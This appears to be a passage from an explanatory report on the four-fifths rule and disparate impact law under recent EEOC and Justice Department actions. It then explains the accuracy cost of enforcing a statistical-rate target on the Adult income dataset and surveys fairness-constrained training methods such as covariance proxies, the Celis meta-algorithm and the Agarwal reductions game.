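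Under the opinion, unequal results, such as a low ratio, could still help to prove intentional discrimination, and the Office accepts disparate impact liability where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of such discrimination. According to the Justice Department, the practical effect is that employers can use tests related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups have different results.

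Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, disputes the central claim. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows argues that the law does not force employers to favour anyone, because it forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race and sex. The opinion also relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts. Burrows replies that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing a district, whereas the employment rules are race-neutral.

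Burrows also argues on practical grounds that disparate impact law gives employers a reason to check that an automated hiring tool predicts job performance, and that few other laws do. In 2021, for example, the EEOC obtained a settlement for women whom a company had refused to hire as truck drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully.

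The two sides disagree mainly about how employers respond to the threat of liability. Burrows hopes they will test whether their procedures are job-related, while the Office fears they will adjust the results until the groups look equal. Training a classifier to reach a statistical rate of 0.8 without checking whether its score measures anything relevant to the job is closer to what the Office fears.

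Other agencies followed the opinion. In July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees hiring for the federal civil service, issued an interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The rule, which took effect on 31 July, kept the requirement that hiring procedures be job-related. It will probably have only a limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also gave up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

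In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That month it also sent the proposed rescission of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The agency's published timetable listed a final rule for November 2026, effective in January 2027. No final rule appears to have come out by early December, so the four-fifths sentence is still in the EEOC's regulations.

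### What has not changed

Rescission would remove the 0.8 figure from the EEOC's rules but leave disparate impact in the law. Congress put the three steps in the statute, and only Congress or the courts can remove them. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but does not bind judges.

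Private individuals can therefore still sue, and employers still have the business necessity defence. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), employers would lose an officially approved way of proving business necessity. Courts have long accepted the Guidelines' validation methods and may continue to after the rescission, so the article advises employers to keep their records. The EEOC has separately proposed ending employers' duty to keep the selection records used to calculate the ratio, but that change must first go through public comment.

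The commissioners disagree about giving up such data. The law firm Seyfarth reports that at a July 2026 meeting, Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting workforce demographics, citing disparate impact analysis and new state requirements among its uses. Andrea Lucas, the agency's chair, responded by citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion.

The EEOC's action would not by itself change other agencies' versions of the Guidelines either. The Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in the federal code in mid-June 2026, although the government had already revoked an executive order that was part of its legal basis.

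State and local governments have their own discrimination laws, and some are adding requirements for automated hiring. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor examine it every year and to publish a summary of the results. The summary must include an impact ratio, which uses the same comparison as the four-fifths rule. Auditors must calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which the federal Guidelines leave out. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement, though the published figure may help someone bring a disparate impact claim.

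## The smallest accuracy loss that is possible

When enforcing a statistical rate of 0.8 makes a classifier less accurate, part of the loss comes from the requirement itself, and part may come from a poor method of meeting it. To separate the two, we need to know the accuracy of the best classifier that meets the target. For a perfect predictor of Adult's labels, we can calculate this accuracy with simple arithmetic. Real predictors are often unsure. For them, theory gives the form of the best classifier, but the size of the loss depends on how many people have borderline scores.

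### Starting from perfect predictions

A perfect classifier could raise its statistical rate above 0.36 only by selecting some low-income women or rejecting some high-income men, and each such decision would be an error.

Selecting more women lowers accuracy much less than selecting fewer men. If the men's rate stays at 30.4%, the women's rate has to rise from 10.9% to 0.8 × 30.4% = 24.3%, which means selecting a further 13.4% of women. Women make up 33.2% of the file, so accuracy falls by 0.134 × 0.332, or 4.4 percentage points. Keeping the women's rate at 10.9% and cutting the men's to 13.7% would lower accuracy by two and a half times as much.

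| Target | Extra women selected | Accuracy lost | Or: men rejected | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 2,170 | 4.4 points | about 5,460 | 11.2 points |
| 1 | about 3,150 | 6.4 points | about 6,350 | 13.0 points |

Combining the two doesn't help. Lowering the men's rate by one percentage point reduces accuracy by 0.67 points. At a target of 0.8, it also means that 0.8% fewer of the women need to be selected, but this recovers only 0.27 points. The best possible accuracy on these labels is therefore 95.6% at a statistical rate of 0.8 and 93.6% at full equality. With incomplete records removed, the losses are 4.4 and 6.5 points.

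For any target τ above 0.36, the loss is

π_w × (τ × 30.4% − 10.9%)

where π_w is the women's share of the records. This is a straight line, and raising the target by 0.1 always costs about one point.

### A floor under the error rate

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a classifier selects two groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. On Adult that difference is 19.45 percentage points, so at least one sex must have an error rate of 9.7% or more.

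Each mistake adds one person to a group's selected members or removes one, so the group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. If both groups have the same selection rate q, the error rate is at least the distance from q to 30.4% for men and from q to 10.9% for women. For any q, these two distances add up to at least 19.45 points.

As Zhao and Gordon point out, their bound gives the groups equal weight whatever their sizes, so overall error can still be small if most of the mistakes are in a minority group. On Adult, overall error is lowest when all the mistakes are among women, who make up 33.2% of the data, and 33.2% of 19.45 points is the 6.4 points calculated above. By the same argument, a target ratio of 0.8 requires the women's error rate plus 0.8 times the men's to be at least 13.4 points, so the overall error rate must be at least 4.4%.

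These are limits on a classifier's total error, not on how much accuracy it loses. An ordinary logistic regression on Adult misclassifies about 7% of women and about 19% of men, for a total of 26 points, which is well above the bound. The bound therefore rules out 97% accuracy at a statistical rate of 0.8, but it doesn't show that a classifier with 85% accuracy must lose any accuracy to reach that rate. Whether such a loss is necessary depends on the information the classifier has about each person.

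### The best rule when predictions are uncertain

Let η (eta) be the true probability that a person with given attributes, including sex, has an income above $50,000. If the classifier selects this person, it is wrong with probability 1 − η, and if it rejects them, it is wrong with probability η. Selecting them therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by

(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η

This is negative when η is above 1/2, so the classifier with the lowest possible error, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, selects everyone with η above 1/2 and rejects everyone with η below it.

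Now add the requirement that the women's selection rate, q_w, be at least τ times the men's, q_m. The standard technique is to put a price on missing the target. Instead of minimising error alone, one minimises

error + λ × (τ × q_m − q_w)

where the multiplier λ (lambda) is zero or more and sets the price. Let π_m be the men's share of the records. Selecting one more woman raises q_w in proportion to 1/π_w, because she is one member of a group of that size, so it reduces the penalty in proportion to λ/π_w. It is worth selecting her if (1 − 2η) − λ/π_w is negative. Selecting one more man raises the penalty in proportion to τλ/π_m, so it is worth selecting him if (1 − 2η) + τλ/π_m is negative. Rearranging gives two cut-offs:

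- select a woman if η > 1/2 − λ/(2π_w)
- select a man if η > 1/2 + τλ/(2π_m)

On Adult, with λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the cut-off is 0.35 for women and 0.56 for men. The women's cut-off moves about two and a half times as far as the men's, partly because women are the smaller group, so each woman selected changes her group's rate more, and partly because lowering the men's rate by one point lowers the required women's rate by only 0.8 points.

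The multiplier λ is the accuracy lost by raising the women's selection rate by one more percentage point, about 0.1 points. A woman at the cut-off has a probability of about 0.35, so selecting her adds 0.30 expected mistakes, and one percentage point of women is 0.33% of all records. Rejecting men at their cut-off of 0.56 loses the same accuracy for the same progress towards the target. If one of these changes lost less accuracy than the other, a classifier that used it more would be more accurate.

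The remaining step is to find the λ at which the women's rate is exactly τ times the men's, which training algorithms do in different ways. No classifier that meets the target can be more accurate than the one that minimizes the total at that λ. Any classifier that meets the target has a penalty of zero or less, so if its error were also lower, its total would be below the minimum.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that separate cut-offs are optimal for both the ratio and the parity gap, though the cut-offs differ between the two. Their argument first fixes the number of women and the number of men to select. Accuracy is then highest if the classifier takes the people with the highest η in each group, which amounts to applying a cut-off to each group.

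*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives explicit cut-offs for the parity gap from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on designing the most powerful statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms. The two problems are alike because the aim in both is to get the most benefit from each unit of a limited allowance. The paper's cut-offs have the form given above without the factor τ. With λ = 0.1, the men's cut-off would be 0.575 instead of 0.56.

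In the special case of a perfect predictor, every rejected woman has η = 0, so no one is borderline, and λ has to reach π_w before the women's cut-off falls to zero. All low-earning women are then tied, and the classifier can choose among them by lottery. Smaller ties are likely on Adult because many attributes are categories or whole numbers, so different people can have identical records.

### Why the first gains are cheap

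A woman with η = 0.49 is almost as likely to be above the income line as below it. Selecting her adds only 0.02 expected mistakes, while selecting a woman with η = 0.1 adds 0.8. A good method therefore changes borderline decisions first. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) covers the extreme case in which many people have η of exactly 1/2. If changing the decisions for those people is enough to meet the target, no accuracy is lost.

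The table shows the process for an invented population of 1,000 women and 2,000 men. An ordinary classifier selects 80 of the women and 500 of the men, and the target statistical rate is 0.8. Every man the classifier selects has η above 0.6, except the 50 men in the fourth row.

| Change | Women selected | Men selected | Statistical rate | Expected mistakes added so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 500 | 0.32 | 0 |
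| Select 30 women with η = 0.45 | 110 | 500 | 0.44 | 3 |
| Select 40 women with η = 0.40 | 150 | 500 | 0.60 | 11 |
| Reject 50 men with η = 0.55 | 150 | 450 | 0.67 | 16 |
| Select 30 women with η = 0.25 | 180 | 450 | 0.80 | 31 |

The first step raises the ratio by 0.12 and adds three mistakes, while the last raises it by 0.13 and adds 15. Together, the steps add 31 mistakes among 3,000 people, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. If the classifier had been certain about everyone, it would have had to select 120 more women, and each selection would have added one mistake, lowering accuracy by four points.

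An uncertain classifier can thus lose less accuracy than a perfect one, although it is less accurate both before and after the change. This should apply to most ordinary classifiers on Adult, because they are unsure about many people near the income line. The 4.4 points calculated for perfect predictions are therefore a poor forecast of how much accuracy a real classifier will lose.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, turned this reasoning into a score for each decision. They divide the improvement in the parity gap from reversing a decision by the expected loss in accuracy, then reverse the decisions with the highest scores. They compare this with university admissions, where efforts to reduce the gender gap typically disadvantage applicants with borderline academic ability.

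### The shape of the trade-off curve

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked what the best accuracy is that one can expect at each level of fairness. In the 2017 version of the paper, they use the term "fairness frontier" for the curve that shows the smallest possible loss for each fairness target.

How strict a fairness target can be before accuracy falls, and how fast it then falls, depend on how closely predicting the label resembles predicting a person's group. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with a single attribute spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true label is positive when the attribute is above 0, and a person belongs to the protected group when it is above a threshold t. When t is close to 0, the label and the group nearly coincide, and even a modest fairness target reduces accuracy. As t moves away from 0, they overlap less,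 and a stricter target can be met without losing accuracy. On Adult, attributes such as marital status and weekly hours help to predict both income and sex, so we should expect some loss.

In the same example, the loss rises in a straight line once it begins, as it does for perfect predictions on Adult. When Menon and Williamson replaced the deterministic labels with probabilities that rise gradually with the attribute, the loss followed a curve instead.

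Zeng and colleagues proved that the smallest possible error is a convex function of the permitted parity gap. Each further reduction in the gap therefore raises this error by at least as much as an equal reduction before it. This supports the usual advice to be wary of closing the last few points of the gap.

The proof does not carry over to the ratio, and Menon and Williamson warn that their own convexity result does not cover it either. Suppose, for example, that a classifier selects 10% of women and 40% of men, that the only way to raise the ratio is to reject more men, and that each rejection lowers accuracy by the same amount. Raising the ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 means lowering the men's rate by 20 points. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes another 6.7 points, and from 0.75 to 1 another 3.3, so each step loses less accuracy than the one before.

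The slope of the curve at a given target is λ times the men's selection rate. If λ is 0.1 and the classifier selects 20% of men, raising the target from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. A higher target usually means a larger λ, which makes the curve steeper, but it also means a lower selection rate for men, which makes it flatter. On Adult, the women's cut-off moves much further than the men's, so the change in λ will probably outweigh the change in the men's selection rate. The loss should therefore rise faster at higher targets, though no theorem guarantees this.

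### When the classifier cannot use sex

A group-blind classifier cannot apply separate cut-offs to men and women. It can only respond to how likely each person is to be a woman. Let p be that probability, given the other attributes, and let η now be the probability of a high income given the same attributes. The penalty for selecting someone is then an average of the penalties for a woman and for a man, weighted by p, and the best rule is to select the person if

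η > 1/2 − (λ/2) × [p/π_w − τ(1 − p)/π_m]

When p is 1, this is the women's cut-off, and when p is 0, it is the men's. In between, the cut-off varies from person to person. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.8 on Adult, it takes these values:

| Probability that the person is a woman | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.56 |

Menon and Williamson derived the general form of this rule. Zeng and colleagues give a version for the parity gap in which the correction again depends on the probability of belonging to each group.

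A group-blind rule can't be more accurate than the best group-aware rule, because a group-aware classifier is free to ignore sex and use the same rule. Lipton and colleagues proved that when both rules have the same selection rate for each group, the group-blind rule is strictly less accurate unless the two make the same decisions. The group-aware rule selects the most likely high earners within each sex, whereas the group-blind rule sometimes passes over a woman with a higher η in favour of another woman whose attributes are more typical of women.

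The group-blind rule can even reject women whom the ordinary classifier would have selected. For example, a woman with η = 0.52 may have an occupation, hours and marital status that are much more common among men, so that p is 0.1. The ordinary classifier selects her, and so does the group-aware rule, which lowers the cut-off for women. The group-blind rule rejects her because its cut-off for her is 0.54.

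Lipton and colleagues showed this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women five. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A classifier with no fairness constraint was 96% accurate, and its hiring rate for women was 26% of its rate for men. They then applied the group-blind method of Zafar and colleagues, which raised the women's rate to 105% of the men's and cut accuracy to 74%. The method raised the women's rate by favouring long hair, so several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers and some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

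A rough calculation from the public recipe for the simulated data suggests that even the best group-aware rule would be only about 80% accurate at equal hiring rates. About 16 of the 22 points lost were therefore unavoidable, because experience almost completely determined the labels and the two sexes differed so much in experience. The other six or so came from using hair as a substitute for sex, the particular training method, and chance in a test set of 600 people.

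If the other attributes reveal sex completely, the group-blind rule can reproduce the group-aware one with the same accuracy. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be at least as legally suspect as one that uses sex openly. They add that group-blind methods give developers a reason to collect attributes that predict sex but not the outcome, since these would improve the trade-off.

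Adult is fairly close to this case for married people, because the relationship column distinguishes husbands from wives. For single people, the classifier has to rely on weaker clues such as occupation and hours. Leaving out sex should therefore be a small disadvantage.

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, tested several methods with and without access to the protected attributes on Adult and on COMPAS, a criminal-risk dataset. For every fairness method, access made a bigger difference on COMPAS than on Adult. They attribute this to COMPAS being smaller, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate. The relationship column in Adult could be another reason, and their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

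Yang and colleagues also extended the theory to ratio constraints with more than two groups, such as combinations of sex and race. The best group-aware rule still has one cut-off per group. But their ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the whole population, so the same target means something different than it does for statistical rate. With Adult's proportions of men and women, if the women's rate is 0.8 of the overall rate, it is only about 0.73 of the men's rate.

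### What the theory takes for granted

All these rules depend on the true value of η, which nobody knows for Adult. A researcher has to estimate it from the records, and errors can rank people in the wrong order. If a classifier gives a woman a score of 0.45 when her true probability is 0.2, selecting her seems to add 0.1 expected mistakes but really adds 0.6. Cut-offs that meet the target on the training data may also fail to meet it for new people.

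Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object to the whole approach because the optimal cut-offs describe a population that researchers see only through a sample. In small samples, estimation error can make it appear that no classifier satisfies all the fairness requirements. Their experiments used COMPAS and a newer income dataset, not Adult, and imposed several requirements at once. They found that estimating the cut-offs could be highly sensitive to noise. The problem should be milder with Adult's tens of thousands of records and a single requirement, although few of those records are for high-earning women.

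Estimation also complicates the comparison between a method's accuracy loss and the smallest possible loss. The theoretical loss is relative to the best unconstrained classifier, while the experimental loss is relative to whatever unconstrained classifier the researcher trained. If that classifier is a plain logistic regression that misses some patterns in the data, a more flexible constrained classifier could match its accuracy and appear to meet the target without losing accuracy. A fair test trains both classifiers on the same attributes with the same kind of model. Even then, the model may be unable to represent the best rule. For instance, a single logistic regression without the sex column has a straight decision boundary, while the optimal group-blind boundary may be curved.

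The theory also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Selecting a woman labeled "not over $50,000" counts as a mistake in every calculation above, including the 4.4 points. That would be the wrong way to count if the labels were biased.

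## How the constraint is built into training

Given the true probabilities, an algorithm could directly calculate the most accurate classifier for a given statistical rate. In practice it has to learn the classifier from labelled records, usually by adjusting weights in small steps. Such small changes usually leave the ratio of selection rates the same, so the ratio doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. Researchers have dealt with this by training on an easier condition, by solving many simpler problems, by reweighting the records, or by training as usual and adjusting the cut-offs afterwards. These methods differ in what they guarantee and in whether the finished classifier needs a person's sex as an input.

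### Why the ratio is hard to train on

Most training algorithms for logistic regression and neural networks use gradients. They calculate how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then move the weights in the direction that lowers it. A selection rate usually does not respond to such small changes, because it counts people above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, raising a woman's score from 0.30 to 0.45 leaves the women's rate unchanged, but raising it from 0.499 to 0.501 makes the rate jump because one more woman is selected. As Zafar and colleagues point out, the ratio of selection rates does not change while everyone stays on the same side of the decision boundary. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

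The constraint is also not convex in the weights. With a convex constraint, the average of any two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, which is much of why convex problems are easy to solve reliably. As an invented example, suppose a classifier selects everyone who works more than a certain number of hours a week. A threshold of 20 hours selects 95% of men and 85% of women, and a threshold of 60 hours selects 10% of men and 9% of women. In both cases, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is about 0.9. But the halfway threshold of 40 hours might select 60% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.5, which misses a target of 0.8. An algorithm that starts near 60 hours could get stuck there even if the best answer is near 20.

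Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point out that the rates depend on the whole dataset, so recalculating them at every training step can take a lot of computation. But one can also estimate the rates from unlabelled records, which are cheaper to collect.

These difficulties come from searching over weights. If one could instead choose directly how likely each kind of person is to be selected, both selection rates would be simple averages of those choices, and the requirement

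women's rate − 0.8 × men's rate ≥ 0

would be linear, which is the easiest kind of constraint to handle. Several of the methods below take advantage of this.

### Limiting a covariance instead

Zafar and colleagues replace the ratio with a proxy constraint, a limit on the covariance between sex and the signed distance from the decision boundary:

−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Here N is the number of training records, zᵢ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and z̄ is the share of men. The distance d(xᵢ) is positive for people the classifier selects and negative for the others. In logistic regression it is the total t that the formula converts into a score. The researcher chooses the limit c.

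The covariance is easier to interpret in another form. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, show that it equals

(men's share) × (women's share) × (men's average distance − women's average distance)

In Adult's complete records, the shares of men and women multiply to 0.22, so a limit of c = 0.01 allows the two groups' average totals to differ by about 0.046. Near the decision boundary, a difference that size changes a person's score by about one percentage point.

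The total t is a linear function of the weights, so the constraint is convex and a standard solver can find the best solution. No other set of weights has both a lower training loss and a smaller covariance. That is the whole guarantee, and it does not cover the ratio. Suppose a classifier gives ten men and ten women these totals:

| | Totals | Average total | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | three at +2, seven at −2 | −0.8 | 30% |
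| Women | one at +10, nine at −2 | −0.8 | 10% |

The averages are equal, so the covariance is zero, but the statistical rate is 0.33. One woman far above the boundary raises the women's average to match the men's, even though two fewer women are selected. In the 2019 version of their paper, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not imply equal selection rates, and say that this is why they call the measure a proxy. The converse isn't true in general either, although they state that equal selection rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large training set. If two more of the women in the table had totals of +10, both groups would have a selection rate of 30%, but the women's average total would be 1.6, above the men's.

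The proxy is most reliable when the totals have a similar spread and shape in both groups, because similar shares of people then fall above the boundary if the averages are equal. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism of relaxed constraints in general, arguing that the resulting guarantees typically hold only under strong assumptions about the data. No formula converts a target ratio into a value of c, so a researcher has to train at several values and measure the ratio each time.

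The classifier uses sex during training but not to make predictions. The method works for logistic regression and support vector machines, including those with curved boundaries. It can handle several protected attributes by adding a constraint for each. Zafar and colleagues suggest a separate constraint for every combination of sex and race if disparities between subgroups are a concern.

Another version of the method protects individuals by minimising the covariance while limiting how much each chosen person's loss may grow. If the limit is zero for a high-earning woman whom the ordinary classifier selected, her score cannot fall. These individual limits are stricter than a limit on the total loss, so they can lower accuracy more for the same degree of equality.

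Others have looked for proxies that follow the yes/no decision more closely. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the covariance constraint as a linear relaxation because it replaces the decision with the raw score, and contrasts it with versions that ignore how far a person is from the boundary on one side. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) starts from a limit on the parity gap, which consists of two limits because neither group's selection rate may exceed the other's by too much. The method replaces the yes/no count with a convex function in one limit and a concave function in the other, which makes the whole problem convex. The solver therefore works with approximate selection rates.

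### Splitting the ratio into bounded problems

The meta-algorithm of Celis and colleagues estimates the relevant probabilities and then calculates the best classifier for those estimates, instead of searching over weights to satisfy the ratio. For a target τ and a slack ε, it has four steps.

1. Fit a model of how attributes, sex and income occur together in the training records. For each combination of attributes x, the model estimates how common x is, the probability η(x) of a high income, and the probability p(x) that the person is a woman.
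2. Replace the ratio constraint with ⌈τ/ε⌉ separate problems, where the brackets mean rounding up. In problem number i, the selection rate of each group must lie between (i − 1)ε and iε/τ.
3. Find the most accurate classifier for each problem.
4. Keep the most accurate of these classifiers, judged by the estimated probabilities.

With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, there are 80 problems. The table shows a few of them.

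| Problem | Lowest rate allowed | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 15% | 20% |
| 17 | 16% | 21.25% |
| 80 | 79% | 100% |

The ranges overlap so that at least one of them contains both of the best classifier's selection rates. Suppose the most accurate classifier with a ratio of at least 0.8 selects 15.5% of women and 19% of men. Problem 16 allows both rates, so its solution is at least as accurate. In general, if a classifier meets the target and its lowest rate is below iε, its highest rate must be below iε/τ, which is the upper limit in problem i. Many of the 80 problems cannot provide the final classifier. Problem 80, for example, requires selecting at least 79% of each sex, although only about a quarter of people in Adult are above the income line.

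Fixed limits make each problem linear, so it has a solution in the form of a rule with one multiplier per group. The group-blind rule selects a person if

η(x) − 1/2 + λ_w × p(x)/π_w + λ_m × (1 − p(x))/π_m > 0

where π_w and π_m are the shares of women and men. A positive λ_w raises the women's selection rate to the lower limit, and a negative one reduces it to the upper limit. If the women's rate is strictly between the limits, λ_w is zero. To find the multipliers, call the left-hand side s(x) and minimise

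average of max(0, s(x)) − B_w − B_m

where B_w is λ_w times the lower limit if λ_w is positive, and λ_w times the upper limit if it is negative. B_m is the same for men. This function is convex and has only two unknowns, however many attributes the data contain, so each of the 80 problems is small.

If the estimated probabilities are correct, the result is at least as accurate as the best classifier with a ratio of 0.8, and it satisfies

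lowest rate ≥ 0.8 × highest rate − 0.01

The constraint subtracts the slack from a selection rate, not from the ratio of selection rates, so a classifier that selects 20% of men could have a ratio of 0.75.

If the estimates are wrong, the guarantee weakens, and the right-hand side of the inequality falls by a further κ. Celis and colleagues define κ as twice the largest error in the estimated model's selection rate for any group under any classifier. With κ = 0.05, a classifier that selects 20% of men might select only 10% of women. The error rate can also exceed that of the best classifier that meets a slightly stricter target. The excess is at most twice the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two.

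This guarantee applies to the whole population rather than to the training records. But nobody can calculate κ or the distance for Adult, because the true distribution is unknown. Celis and colleagues used Gaussian Naive Bayes in their experiments, a simple model that treats attributes as independent within each class. Adult's marital status and relationship columns are not independent, and Celis and colleagues attribute some of the accuracy lost on Adult to this simple model.

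The proof also gives a single fixed rule with no randomness, which implicitly assumes that few people are exactly at the cut-off. If many identical records are tied there, selecting all or none of them may violate the limits, in which case the classifier would have to choose among them at random.

Statistical rate can be enforced by solving one convex problem instead of 80. In an appendix, Celis and colleagues do this by applying multipliers directly to the ratio constraint, which also removes ε from the guarantee. The split is needed for measures such as the false discovery rate, where the classifier's decisions also determine who is counted. It also needs only one multiplier per group, or 10 for ten groups, while the direct method needs one for every ordered pair of groups, or 90. But the split becomes slow when there are several requirements, since two of them, each with τ = 0.8 and ε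 = 0.01, produce 80 × 80 = 6,400 problems.

The method has a group-blind and a group-aware version. At prediction time, the group-blind version calculates p(x), the probability that a person is a woman, from attributes other than sex. The group-aware version uses the recorded sex, so p(x) is always 0 or 1.

### A game over the price of violations

Agarwal and colleagues' method works with any kind of classifier, including decision trees and neural networks, as long as its ordinary training algorithm accepts a different weight for each record. They call the method a reduction because it reduces fair training to a series of weighted training problems.

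The weights come from putting a price λ on missing the target. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the target ratio is 0.8. In the full Adult file, each selected woman then earns a credit of 0.1/0.332 = 0.30, and each selected man incurs a charge of 0.8 × 0.1/0.668 = 0.12. An ordinary mistake costs 1. Adding these up gives the amount at stake in each decision, which becomes the record's weight:

| Record | Ordinary weight | Weight at λ = 0.1 |
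|---|---|---|
| Woman above the income line | 1 | 1.30 |
| Woman below the income line | 1 | 0.70 |
| Man above the income line | 1 | 0.88 |
| Man below the income line | 1 | 1.12 |

Missing a high-earning woman now adds more to the weighted error than selecting a low-earning one, and the reverse is true for men. A classifier that uses sex and minimises the weighted error will select a woman if her probability of a high income is above 0.35 and a man if his is above 0.56. These are the same cut-offs that the theory gives for this value of λ. If λ exceeds 0.332, the credit for selecting a low-earning woman is greater than the penalty for the mistake, and the algorithm trains as though her label were positive.

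The remaining task is to find the right price. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a classifier and tries to make the error plus the penalty as small as possible. The other chooses the price and tries to make the same sum as large as possible. With a single constraint, a round goes as follows:

1. The price player sets λ, starting at half of a fixed maximum.
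2. The learner retrains the classifier with the weights for that price.
3. If the new classifier misses the target, the price rises. If it more than meets the target, the price falls.

The algorithm averages the players' choices over all rounds so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by changing its choice.

The price often does not settle down. Suppose that, at any price just below 0.2, the learner produces a classifier A, and at any price just above it, a classifier B:

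| | Women selected | Men selected | Statistical rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 20% | 0.6 | 15.0% |
| B | 18% | 20% | 0.9 | 16.2% |
| A for one third of predictions, B for two thirds | 16% | 20% | 0.8 | 15.8% |

A misses the target, so the penalty for missing it rises and the learner switches to B. B exceeds the target, so the penalty falls and the learner switches back to A. The average over many rounds approaches a mixture of the two that meets the target, so the method returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of the stored classifiers at random for each prediction. In the example, the mixture has 0.4 points less error than B.

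Randomising also makes the search a linear problem, even when the search over single classifiers is not, because a mixture's error and selection rates are weighted averages of its members' rates. But two people with identical records can get different predictions. A woman whom B selects and A rejects would get a positive prediction two times out of three, and could get a different answer by applying again. This is harmless on Adult but would be hard to defend to someone refused a loan.

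Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that, within the tolerance, the mixture has the lowest training error of any mixture that meets the constraints. They also give guarantees for new data that allow for sampling error in the rates. These guarantees assume that the learner always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Cotter and colleagues object that this assumption avoids the practical difficulty, since real algorithms have trouble optimising yes/no counts. Ordinary weighted logistic regression, for instance, minimises a smooth loss instead of the weighted number of mistakes.

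The method uses sex to set the weights but needs it at prediction time only if the researcher includes it among the attributes.

A version without randomisation, called grid search, trains one classifier for each of many fixed penalty weights on the constraint and keeps the one that best balances accuracy and fairness. Cotter and colleagues report that, in the experiments where Agarwal's group compared the two approaches, these single classifiers generally did as well on test data as the mixtures. Grid search becomes impractical with many constraints, because every combination of penalty weights needs its own classifier. *FIFA* (2022) points out that it can still be preferable for large models, because a mixture requires storing all the intermediate models.

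The best-known form of the method limits the parity gap, but the method can also enforce any target ratio, because that too is a linear condition on the two rates. The limit usually applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit, as Defrance and colleagues note about the version in the AI Fairness 360 software. With Adult's proportions of men and women, the gap can be about one and a half times the limit, so a limit of 0.02 allows a gap of about three percentage points.

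### Smooth training, true counts

Even the weighted problems are hard for neural networks. A natural approach is to replace the yes/no count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the cut-off, which provides a useful gradient. But a classifier that satisfies the smooth constraint may still violate the real one, or go further than the real one requires and lose accuracy unnecessarily.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, changed the game so that the learner adjusts the weights using smooth selection rates, while the other player sets the penalty using the true counts. Suppose the smooth rates give a ratio of 0.8 while the true ratio is 0.65. If both players used smooth rates, training could stop there. Here, the penalty keeps rising while the true ratio is too low, so the learner keeps raising the smooth ratio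 until the true one reaches the target.

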